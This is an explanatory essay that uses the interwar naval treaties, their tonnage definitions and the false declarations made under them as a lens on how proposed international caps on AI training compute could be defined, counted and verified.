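# What the failures of the interwar naval treaties teach about verifying limits on AI training compute

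## The naval treaties and the proposed limits on AI training

Between 1922 and 1936 the world's largest naval powers signed a series of treaties that limited their warships. The treaties set numerical limits, such as the total tonnage of each country's battleships and the maximum caliber of guns. Each government reported its own figures to the others, and no treaty gave anyone the right to inspect a foreign dockyard. Some governments reported false tonnages, and all of them looked for ways to strengthen their navies that the limits did not cover. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving, and the limits on the size of fleets lapsed two years later.

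A compute cap would place a similar limit on artificial intelligence. It would forbid anyone to train an AI model with more than a stated number of arithmetic operations, and its supporters would check compliance mainly by tracking the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. No such international rule exists yet. The naval treaties are useful for studying how one might fail, since they too bound great powers to a number that stood in for strength, and historians know a fair amount about how that measure failed.

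### Why the powers negotiated in 1921

Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, a short history for the US Navy, put financial worries first among the First World War victors' motives for the treaty. France and Italy had war damage to repair and could not afford new fleets. Britain had the strongest navy and did not fear France or Italy, but it worried about the United States and Japan, whose economies had suffered far less and whose shipyards had kept building battleships after the armistice. But Japan had chronic economic difficulties and too few raw materials.

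Voters pushed in the same direction, because many blamed the arms races before 1914 for the war. In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson proposed adding more than 50 first-line ships to the US fleet, enough to overtake the British. Then the American wartime boom gave way to recession, and Warren Harding won the 1920 election promising a "return to normalcy". Harding's secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, called the naval powers to a conference in Washington, which ran from 12 November 1921 to 6 February 1922. The organisers left Germany out, believing the Treaty of Versailles had already dealt with its navy.

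The preamble to the resulting treaty gives two aims: to help maintain the general peace and "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament". Governments could want the second without much trust in each other, because each was giving up ships it would have struggled to pay for.

### What each agreement limited

The Washington treaty dealt mainly with capital ships, meaning warships other than aircraft carriers that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun larger than 8 inches. In practice these were battleships and battlecruisers. The full text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), combines quantitative limits on the total each country could have with qualitative limits on each ship. The totals for capital ships were 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy,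 a ratio of 5:5:3 among the three largest navies. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. The treaty measured tonnage by "standard displacement", which excluded fuel and reserve feed water.

The tonnage totals did not apply immediately. The treaty named the capital ships that each country could keep: 18 American, 22 British, and ten each for Japan, France and Italy. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of all their others, including those still under construction. The ships Britain kept, including the 41,200-ton *Hood*, came to 580,450 tons. This would fall to Britain's permitted total of 525,000 only as new ships replaced old ones, normally after twenty years of service. With some exceptions, no country could lay down a new capital ship for ten years. Disposing of a ship meant sinking it, breaking it up or converting it into a target.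 For the first batch, the owner had to remove or destroy the guns, the revolving parts of the turrets and the range-finders, among other things, within six months of the treaty taking effect.

Aircraft carriers had their own totals: 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy. A single carrier could weigh up to 27,000 tons, but each country could build two of up to 33,000 tons within its total and could build them from hulls it would otherwise have had to scrap.

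The treaty limited every other warship to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but set no totals, so a country could build as many cruisers, destroyers and submarines as it could pay for. The powers tried to close this gap at Geneva in 1927. Somogyi and Blanton attribute the conference's failure to the absence of France and Italy and to disagreement among the other powers over how to divide the tonnage of lighter ships.

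They partly succeeded in London three years later. Part III of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed on 22 April 1930, set totals for the lighter classes, but only for the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan. France and Italy signed the treaty but did not accept Part III.

| Total tonnage allowed at the end of 1936 | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
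|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Cruisers with smaller guns | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

Japan was allowed about 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavier cruisers, about 70 per cent in lighter cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. The treaty also limited most individual submarines to 2,000 tons, removed nine more old capital ships from the three largest battle fleets, and barred new capital ships until the end of 1936, except for some that France and Italy were still entitled to build. Because France and Italy were not bound by the new totals, Part III contained an escalator clause. If Britain, the United States or Japan thought that construction by a country outside those totals threatened its security, it could notify the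 other two and exceed its limits, and they could then increase theirs in proportion.

By 1935 Germany was rebuilding its navy despite the Treaty of Versailles. Britain responded with a bilateral agreement that allowed the German fleet to grow to 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's tonnage, so the limit moved with the size of the Commonwealth's fleet. Somogyi and Blanton judge that the agreement effectively dismantled the treaty's naval disarmament clauses.

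The last of the agreements, the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, had only three main signatories: the United States, France and Britain, which was joined by several of its Dominions. Japan had already given notice of withdrawal, and Italy stayed out after the League of Nations imposed sanctions on it for invading Ethiopia. The treaty set no limits on total fleet tonnage. It kept the 35,000-ton ceiling for a capital ship and cut the largest gun to 14 inches, with a return to 16 if any of the Washington powers failed to accept the lower figure by April 1937. It limited carriers to 23,000 tons and ruled out new cruisers with 8-inch guns until 1943. A broader escalator clause allowed signatories to exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty built a ship that broke them. Under Article 29, none of the treaty's provisions was to be a precedent for any future treaty.

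| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November 1921 | The Washington conference opens |
| 6 February 1922 | Five powers sign the Washington treaty, which takes effect in August 1923 |
| 1927 | Talks at Geneva on cruisers, destroyers and submarines fail |
| 22 April 1930 | The London treaty adds totals for those classes, for three powers |
| December 1934 | Japan gives the two years' notice that ends the Washington treaty |
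| June 1935 | Britain and Germany make their bilateral agreement |
| 25 March 1936 | The second London treaty sets limits per ship, without totals |
| 31 December 1936 | The Washington treaty and the 1930 totals lapse |
| 31 December 1942 | The term of the second London treaty ends, in the middle of the Second World War |

### Training runs, AI chips and compute caps

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine what it does with an input. A training run sets these parameters. The computer passes data through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats these steps an enormous number of times. Each repetition takes many multiplications and additions, known as floating-point operations, or FLOP. The model's training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole run.

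Developers train AI models on specialised chips, which fill data centres and also run the models after training. One widely used chip is Nvidia's H100. Training compute is roughly the number of chips, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the length of the run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) works through a small case using sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. On fairly optimistic assumptions, each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, so the sixteen would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations (FLOP) and two years to reach 10^24. By the same arithmetic, ten thousand H100s would reach 10^24 in about 28 hours. Finishing a very large run in a reasonable time therefore takes a great many chips, which is why the chips are worth tracking.

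A compute cap forbids training runs above a stated number of FLOP. A reporting threshold is set lower, and a developer must declare any run that exceeds it but may still carry it out.

Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit a model's capabilities directly rather than the computation used to train it, but nobody can confidently predict before training what a new model will be able to do. By the time anyone can test it, the model exists, and if it is dangerous to run, governments have to control its use as well as its creation, which requires more invasive measures. A developer can estimate a training run's computation before starting, and an inspector can relate it to physical equipment. Computation has also tracked capability reasonably well in recent years, since the more capable models have mostly come from larger runs.

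The naval treaties used tonnage as a proxy for fighting strength, much as the proposed limits use training compute as a proxy for an AI model's capability. The naval negotiators had the easier job, because an experienced designer could tell a good deal about a battleship from its drawings before construction began.

Training compute also becomes a less reliable stand-in for capability as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. After three years at that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had once taken 27 times as many operations. For this reason, they do not think a cap can work by itself, and they also propose restrictions on research.

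Others have proposed limiting something else. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies each adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. They would not pass a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone. Kaplan (2026) replied for the rival company Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published Anthropic's own figures. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. For example, pretraining loss is unaffected by the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would still measure computation but limit how a company divides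 it. In their illustration, research on new capabilities falls from 66 per cent of a company's computing to 20 per cent. Both schemes are meant for companies, and the fullest draft of a cap between states is still the one from Scher and colleagues.

### The agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed

The draft dates from November 2025 and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long argued that AI could cause human extinction. The draft is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely. Scher and colleagues think gaining that knowledge might take decades.

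The core of the proposal is a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a country would have to report each run before it began, hand over the training code, give supervised access to the data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10^22 FLOP, training would be unrestricted. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models.

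To make this verifiable, governments would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s into declared facilities, where monitors could see what the chips were doing. Each country would also keep a registry of who holds each chip and where it is, and chip factories would be monitored too. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, which could make new decisions only by consensus. Either country could also veto decisions of the technical body below the council. The coalition would respond to countries that stayed out or broke the rules with export controls and sanctions at first, and could go as far as disrupting a project.

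A version on the website If Anyone Builds It has the same thresholds but makes an international agency responsible for approving training runs, and a run would count as approved if the agency didn't respond within 30 days. In the Scher draft, by contrast, an American or Chinese inspector could stop the other country's run by withholding a signature.

The cap is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and counted between 50 and 100 existing models above the cap. According to Kaplan, most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, so they could be up to 100 times over the cap.

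In naval terms this is a qualitative limit, like the 35,000 tons allowed for one battleship. The draft has no counterpart to the 525,000 tons allowed for a fleet, so a country could own any number of monitored chips and carry out any number of approved runs. The draft also assigns no national shares, so negotiators avoid a ratio like the 5:5:3 that Japan came to resent, although a council of two members is unequal in another way.

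Because some existing models already exceed the cap in their draft, Scher and colleagues look for earlier agreements that set a limit below what the parties possessed. They cite the Washington treaty, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, and add in a footnote that it lists those ships by name. They also cite the treaty's inventories and notices of replacement as a precedent for declaring chips. They caution that a precedent shows that governments can put such a measure into practice, but not whether it will work. The comparison is also less exact than the footnote suggests, because scrapping a named battleship removed a known object that other navies could look for, while the cap would leave existing models in place. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using those models, since many of their developers have published the parameters.

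### No cap is in force

In early December 2026, no international compute cap was in force, and the United States and China, which would have to lead one, were not publicly negotiating it. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will did not exist, and proposed building up to the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. The two governments have since taken at most an early step of that sort.

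At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described its agenda as exchanging methods for testing advanced models and warning each other of serious incidents. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue came without a commitment to slow AI development. After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent reported an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions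 should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement covers how AI is used and does not limit training.

The naval powers came to Washington in 1921 because each had a building programme it would have been glad to escape. So far, governments also lack such a motive to limit AI training. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports President Trump's statement in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

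## Defining what is counted: tons and operations

A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship and everything on board. It rises when the crew loads fuel, food and ammunition, and falls as they use them. In 1921 each navy had its own convention for how much of this load to include when stating a ship's tonnage. The Washington treaty needed a common convention, because otherwise a limit of 35,000 tons would have allowed a different size of ship in each country. A limit on training compute has the same problem, because current proposals and rules count operations in different ways.

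### Standard displacement

The negotiators required each navy to measure its new ships in one loading condition, which they called standard displacement. Under the definition in Foreign Relations of the United States, the ship had to be "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea", so a navy could not leave out a turret or the crew. The figure included all guns and ammunition, provisions, fresh water for the crew, and stores "of every description that are intended to be carried in war", which ruled out a light peacetime load. The definition excluded fuel and reserve feed water, the spare fresh water that a steamship carries for its boilers. A ton was 2,240 pounds, or 1,016 kilograms.

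The Americans insisted on leaving fuel out of treaty tonnage. According to *The Washington Naval Treaty*, a 2018 post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, the most obvious measure would have included some fraction of a full load of fuel, water, ammunition and provisions. The American delegates objected that their ships had to cross the Pacific and needed far more range than, say, Italian ships built for the Mediterranean. If fuel counted, an American ship would have less weight left for guns and armour than an Italian ship of the same treaty tonnage. Excluding fuel reduced this handicap but did not remove it, because a ship that carries more fuel also needs a bigger hull, and the hull still counted.

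Naval Gazing points out that no ship was ever in the standard condition, with its magazines full and its fuel tanks empty, so a navy had to calculate the figure. The calculation also depended on what each tank was for, since fresh water counted if it was for drinking but not if it was for the boilers. And because the rule did not count fuel, a designer working to a tonnage limit could increase a ship's range while adding little more than the weight of the extra tanks to its counted tonnage.

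The definition applied only to ships completed after the treaty. Ships already in service kept the tonnages their own navies had given them. The likely reason, which the treaty does not state, is that the delegates had bargained over named ships using the old figures, and remeasuring all 70 could have reopened the argument about ratios. The treaty did correct for the metric ton, which is slightly lighter than the treaty ton. The ten ships France kept came to 221,170 metric tons, or about 217,700 treaty tons. The national totals still mixed old and new measurements until new ships replaced the old ones.

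### Two ways to count a training run

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a developer can estimate training compute from the model's design or from chip usage. They accompany the European Union's AI Act, which can place extra duties on the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP but does not cap training.

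For most language models, the calculation from the design is short:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) it trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, come from making the model's prediction, and about four more come from working backwards through the model to find out how to adjust it.

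The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) supplies both inputs for DeepSeek-V3. The model has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", which means that it uses only some of its parts on any one token. These active parts have 37 billion parameters. The developers pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters instead would give 6 × 10^25 operations, about eighteen times as much and well over the European threshold. The European Commission's version of the formula does use the total number of parameters, but the Commission offers it only for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token.

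The calculation from the chips is:

C = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the average fraction of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. It is always below 100 per cent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

DeepSeek pretrained the model on 2,048 H800 chips in just under two months, which took 2.664 million chip-hours. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. If it has the H100's peak speed of 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, then at full speed the chips could have performed:

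2.664 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 990 × 10^12 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The two methods agree only if utilisation was about 35 per cent. That is believable, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assumes 40 per cent for the largest training runs. But the percentage depends on which peak speed one uses. DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the chip's speed. Measured against the 8-bit peak, utilisation was only about 17 per cent.

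This calculation shows that the two methods are compatible, but it cannot confirm either, because it works backwards from the answer to get utilisation. Only the developer can measure utilisation directly, and it varies widely. *Thomson* (2026) applies the Commission's chip formula to its developers' own models. It reports utilisation of 85 per cent in one stage of a small model's training and 35 per cent in another, with an uncertainty of 16.5 percentage points on the lower figure, and uses these measurements to estimate the compute of a larger model. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports utilisation below 10 per cent throughout post-training, the stages that follow pretraining. The same number of hours on the same chips could therefore produce several times as many operations in one project or stage as in another.

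An inspector who knows only how many chips ran, and for how long, can calculate the maximum number of operations they performed. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) makes this point about companies that rent out computing, where a customer's total use is an upper bound on any single run. For DeepSeek-V3, the upper bound at the chips' peak 8-bit speed is 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly six times the estimate from the model's design. An upper bound this loose can show that a small user stayed under a cap, but it cannot show the same for a large one.

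Anyone allowed aboard a completed battleship with the plans could have worked out its weight. A completed model's file shows how many parameters it has but not how many tokens the developer trained it on, so the number of training operations can't be worked out from the file alone.

### Numerical precision

Computers store each number in a fixed quantity of bits. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic less precise but faster, and developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and now 8-bit ones to save time and money. A limit therefore has to specify whether an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 32-bit one.

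*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a draft treaty that would forbid AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, the same limit Scher and colleagues chose two years later. But the draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Read literally, that definition would exclude most of the arithmetic used to train DeepSeek-V3. If lawyers instead converted by the number of bits, four 8-bit operations would count as one 32-bit operation, and DeepSeek-V3's training would total about 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the cap.

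Scher and colleagues avoid this by counting either the actual operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. Using low-precision arithmetic then does not lower the count, and DeepSeek-V3 is more than three times over the cap. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends the same in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute, arguing that capability depends mainly on the total number of operations.

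DeepSeek's tests support counting operations equally, at least down to 8 bits. Its engineers trained two smaller models for about a trillion tokens each, once with mostly 8-bit arithmetic and once with 16-bit. The error of the 8-bit versions stayed within 0.25 per cent of that of the 16-bit versions. Each 8-bit operation did practically the same job as a 16-bit one, so a rule that counted it as half or a quarter of an operation would have let a developer train nearly the same model for a much lower declared total. DeepSeek chose 8-bit arithmetic because it was cheaper, and a cap that discounted 8-bit operations would give every developer near the limit a second reason to use them.

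Scher and colleagues use a different convention for the chips themselves. They measure a chip's capacity by multiplying its speed by the number of bits in each operation, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. That seems sensible for comparing chips, because it gives an H100 the same rating at either precision. But a group of chips with a given rating can use up an allowance of FLOP at different speeds, depending on the precision. The sixteen H100s that take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP with 16-bit arithmetic could do it in half the time with 8-bit.

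Precision is also a problem for existing models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* draws on a widely used dataset of notable models that does not record which precision their developers used. A negotiator could not use that dataset to convert the old figures to a new unit.

### Which operations belong to a model

The formula 6 × N × D covers one pass of training data through one model. Developers do a lot of other computing to produce that model, and the rules differ on how much of it to count.

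One question is whether to count post-training, which covers everything after the initial pretraining, including reinforcement learning. Pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of total training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote with staff at Google DeepMind. DeepSeek-V3 falls within that range. Post-training took 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours and training it to handle longer texts took another 119,000, which together make 4.4 per cent. The Frontier Model Forum would accept approximations that change the total by less than 5 per cent, so a developer could arguably leave both stages out of the count for this model.

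Epoch AI found that the compute used to train models to reason was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining, and could soon make up most of the total. Yet published figures often leave it out. The comparison chart in *Limite 1B* (2026) uses the 6 × N × D formula and omits reinforcement learning for the developers' own model. Its figures for other models come from public reports, and the training stages they include vary by model. A government that used such figures to list existing models would be combining totals measured in different ways, as the 1922 treaty did with national tonnage figures.

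Scher and colleagues count post-training as a training run with its own limit of 10^23 FLOP, whatever the model's original compute, so nobody would need to remeasure old models. The Washington treaty took a similar approach to old ships, limiting later alterations to 3,000 tons of extra protection. The European rules use a relative measure. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, that threshold would be 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, eleven times what Scher and colleagues would allow.

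Developers also use AI models to write training data. For Microsoft's phi-4, Epoch AI estimates that this took computing equal to about 25 per cent of the pretraining budget, which it calls a relatively extreme case. The European Commission counts this computing, even for samples the developer rejects. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. The Commission does not count generated data that is publicly accessible, because it may be impossible to distinguish from the rest of the internet. As with the water on a warship, the same operations can count or not depending on what their owner does with the result. Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. Generating text for later use does not optimise parameters, so their definition seems to exclude it.

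The largest omission may be the compute used to train other models. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the training compute. The Commission excludes the compute used to train teachers and reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI objects that both contribute a good deal to the final model's capabilities.

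There is a reasonable case for the exclusion, since one teacher can have many students, and adding its compute to each of them would count the same operations repeatedly. Under a cap, the teacher would also have to obey the limit itself. But that would not apply to teachers that predate the cap, and Scher and colleagues counted at least 50 existing models above their proposed cap. A small student of one of those models could be well under the limit on paper. Because the count does not capture this, their draft would have to control it through a list of approved training techniques, which applies to runs above 10^22 FLOP.

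Finally, developers discard a lot of work. DeepSeek's chip-hours exclude its earlier research and its experiments with different designs. *Piccolo* (2026) describes a much smaller project but counts all 647 training attempts, which total 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP at the chips' peak speed. The Frontier Model Forum would leave out discarded versions, on the ground that the final model contains nothing from them. The Commission also excludes research that improves a model only through what people learn from it.

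Leaving out discarded work makes sense for estimating how capable one model is, but it makes inspection harder. An inspector watching a data centre would see the chips perform all of these operations, including the abandoned runs. Even an honest company's declared training compute would then fall short of observed use, and the inspector would need to know how much of the gap was legitimate. Recomputation, in which a chip repeats some arithmetic to save the memory needed to store the results, creates the same problem. DeepSeek did this, and the Commission and the Forum both exclude it from the count.

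| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Actual or 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher | 32-bit operations | All operations equal | All operations equal |
| Post-training | Counts as a run, with its own limit | Not specified | Included | Not specified |
| Generated training data | Apparently outside the definition | Not specified | Included unless public | Not specified |
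| Discarded runs | Each counts as a run of its own | Not specified | Excluded if only people learn from them | Excluded |
| Training of a teacher model | Counts as a run of its own | Not specified | Excluded | Not specified |
| Recomputation | Not specified | Not specified | Excluded | Excluded |

The blanks are unsurprising in drafts that nobody has negotiated. MIRI, which published the Scher draft, concedes in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that FLOP accounting still has technical ambiguities and that more work is needed to define the thresholds precisely. The Washington treaty defined a ton in a single sentence that left much less open.

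Even a complete definition would leave some error in the estimates. The European Commission lets developers estimate training compute by any method they believe is accurate to within 30 per cent. On a 35,000-ton battleship, that margin would have been 10,500 tons, more than the largest cruiser the treaty allowed. Such an error may be tolerable in the European law, where crossing the threshold brings paperwork and safety duties, but under a ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a developer could honestly declare 0.8 × 10^24 and still have broken the ban.

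## Declared and actual tonnage

The naval powers agreed on what a ton was, but some still declared false figures. Japan, Italy and Germany built warships that were at least a tenth heavier than they admitted. Without inspectors, other navies had to judge a ship's weight from what they could see, intercept or calculate.

### What the navies declared and built

The declared figures are easy to find because governments announced them, but the true ones mostly came out after the war, and sources still disagree about some ships. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Bismarck (1939); Warship; Battleship* gives the German battleship's displacement as 41,700 tons, while the Battleship Bismarck Website's *Bismarck Technical Characteristics* gives its standard displacement as 43,978 metric tons, or about 43,300 treaty tons. The 41,700 figure is probably also in metric tons, which would make it about 41,000 treaty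 tons. The military history site Weapons and Warfare says this figure excludes ammunition as well as fuel. If so, it is too low as a treaty figure, because standard displacement included ammunition.

The figures for Japan's *Mogami* class come from *MOGAMI light / heavy cruisers*, a page in the online warship encyclopedia Navypedia. For the other four classes, the figures are the ones general naval reference works usually give.

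| Class | Declared tons | Actual standard tons | Excess | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myoko (Japan, cruisers) | 10,000 | about 11,000 | about 10% | Reference works |
| Takao (Japan, cruisers) | 9,850 | about 11,350 | about 15% | Reference works |
| Mogami (Japan, cruisers), as designed in 1931 | 8,500 | 9,500 | 12% | Navypedia |
| Mogami, after rebuilding | 8,500 | 11,200 | 32% | Navypedia |
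| Zara (Italy, cruisers) | 10,000 | 11,300 to 11,700 | 13–17% | Reference works |
| Scharnhorst (Germany, battleships) | 26,000 | 32,100 | 23% | Reference works |
| Bismarck (Germany, battleships) | 35,000 | 41,000 to 43,300 | 17–24% | Royal Museums Greenwich; Battleship Bismarck Website |

Apart from the rebuilt *Mogami* class, every excess in the table is smaller than the 30 per cent error that the European Commission accepts in estimates of training compute. An inspector with that margin of error could not have proved that any of the other ships exceeded its declared tonnage.

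An excess of this size would matter less under a compute cap, though. An extra 6,000 tons gave *Bismarck* better protection than most foreign battleships had. Epoch AI found that pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year, and at that rate an extra 20 per cent is about six weeks' growth. A developer would have to use several times the permitted compute to gain much, and an excess that large should be easier to detect.

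### Deliberate falsehood and accidental weight

A ship can exceed its declared tonnage without anyone having lied. Designers estimate the weight of thousands of parts before construction, and navies ask for additions after construction begins. Showing that a declaration was deliberately false requires knowing what the designers expected the ship to weigh.

The Italian navy knew from the design stage that the *Zara* class would exceed the treaty limit of 10,000 tons. Some admirals thought the previous cruisers had given up too much armour for speed, and they wanted a side belt 200 mm thick, eight 8-inch guns and a speed of at least 32 knots. The designers soon found that no 10,000-ton ship could have all three. The naval command agreed to exceed the limit but told them to save weight where they could, so they thinned the belt to 150 mm, removed the torpedo tubes and used two propellers instead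 of four. The ships were still at least 1,300 tons over. They carried about three times as much armour as the previous class, and Italy could not have fitted that much within the limit.

Germany also planned to exceed the tonnage it declared. *Bismarck*'s sister ship *Tirpitz* had a design displacement of 42,600 tons when Germany was declaring 35,000, according to a postwar report that Weapons and Warfare reproduced in *From an Post-WWII Report* (2017). The report contrasts *Tirpitz* with the British *King George V* and American *Washington* classes, which their designers did plan at 35,000 tons. So a navy could build a modern battleship within the limit if it accepted a smaller ship than *Tirpitz*.

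Germany could have declared the true weight of the two *Scharnhorst*-class ships, 32,100 tons each, without breaking the 35,000-ton limit on a single capital ship. But the 1935 agreement with Britain also limited Germany's total tonnage, and understating the ships' weight made them count for less of that total. The declared weights of the two *Scharnhorsts*, *Bismarck* and *Tirpitz* added up to 122,000 tons. Even on the lower estimates, the four ships weighed about 147,400 tons, so the declarations hid about 25,400 tons, nearly the declared weight of another *Scharnhorst*.

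The *Mogami* class exceeded its declared tonnage partly on purpose and partly because of bad design. According to Navypedia, Japan could still build 50,955 tons of cruisers with smaller guns before the end of 1936, and the Naval Staff decided to use this for four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450. It then asked for fifteen 6.1-inch guns, a speed of 37 knots and magazines that could withstand 8-inch shells, which were stricter requirements than it had set for its 10,000-ton cruisers. The designers welded much of the hull to save weight, but by 1931 the design had reached 9,500 tons. Japan still declared 8,500, the figure it had reached by dividing up its allowance, because at 9,500 tons each it could have built only five cruisers instead of six.

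The ships then grew heavier because the navy had to correct problems caused by excessive weight saving. In March 1934 the torpedo boat *Tomozuru* capsized because it lacked stability, and the navy lowered the superstructures of the new cruisers as a precaution. *Mogami* displaced 11,169 tons on trials, when ships normally carry some fuel. Its hull was so weak that it deformed in slight seas, and soon afterwards a typhoon badly damaged *Mogami* and its sister *Mikuma*. In the summer of 1936 the navy redesigned the class. It replaced most of the welds in heavily loaded parts with rivets, strengthened the hull and added large bulges along the sides for stability. These changes raised the standard displacement to 11,200 tons and reduced the ships' speed by two knots.

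Work on *Mogami* and *Mikuma* continued into 1937 and 1938, after Japan's treaty obligations had ended, so the 32 per cent in the table is a poor measure of how much Japan cheated. The declaration was clearly false by 1,000 tons, the difference between the designed and declared tonnage. Japan's naval authorities knew about this difference before they laid down the first ship.

For the *Myoko* and *Takao* classes, an excess of 10 or 15 per cent could come from a false declaration or from equipment that the navy added to a design that matched the declared tonnage. Even in the second case, Japan could have corrected its figures once the ships were finished.

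### How navies watched one another

Every large navy posted attachés, officers attached to its embassies who reported on the host country's fleet. They could talk to officials, attend launches and pass on rumours. Some of the rumours reached newspapers, and at least one was only partly right. In February 1936 a newspaper item headed *SECRET BUILDING* repeated a *Daily Express* story, attributed to a European country's naval attaché in Tokyo, that Japan had been secretly laying down a 45,000-ton battleship at the end of the year. Japan was in fact secretly designing a much bigger ship, *Yamato*, of about 64,000 tons, but did not lay it down until November 1937.

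Other reports were false. In 1933 *MASS PRODUCTION*, a newspaper report from London, relayed a claim that Japan was storing numbered submarine parts at two naval bases and could weld them into finished boats within days. No such stock appeared in the Second World War. In April 1938 *HIT-AND-RUN FLEET*, a cable from Washington, reported that the US Navy Department had learned of three Japanese "super cruisers" of 16,000 to 18,000 tons, with 12-inch guns and a speed of forty knots. Japan never built them. A navy that believed every such report would have accused Japan of violations it had not committed, and would still have missed some real ones.

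Codebreaking produced more reliable information, but mostly about diplomacy rather than tonnage. American codebreakers read Japan's diplomatic messages during the Washington conference. Webster's *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930* describes how the British did the same to the delegations they hosted. The British controlled the telegraph lines, and their codebreakers deciphered 397 messages. They read nearly all the Japanese codes, though sometimes slowly, and had only partial success with the American ones. The French and Italians sent many of their most important messages by diplomatic bag instead of telegraph.

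The messages helped Britain to judge how far Japan would give way on ratios. In a telegram dated 8 February 1930, which the British did not decipher until 14 March, Japan's naval authorities told their delegates that the Americans' refusal to consider Japan's demands was an insult. But diplomats bargaining over ratios had little reason to telegraph a cruiser's design weight, which the navy and its shipyards could discuss on paper at home. John Ferris, a historian who contributed to Webster's study, writes that intelligence more often than not provides "first-rate information on third-rate issues".

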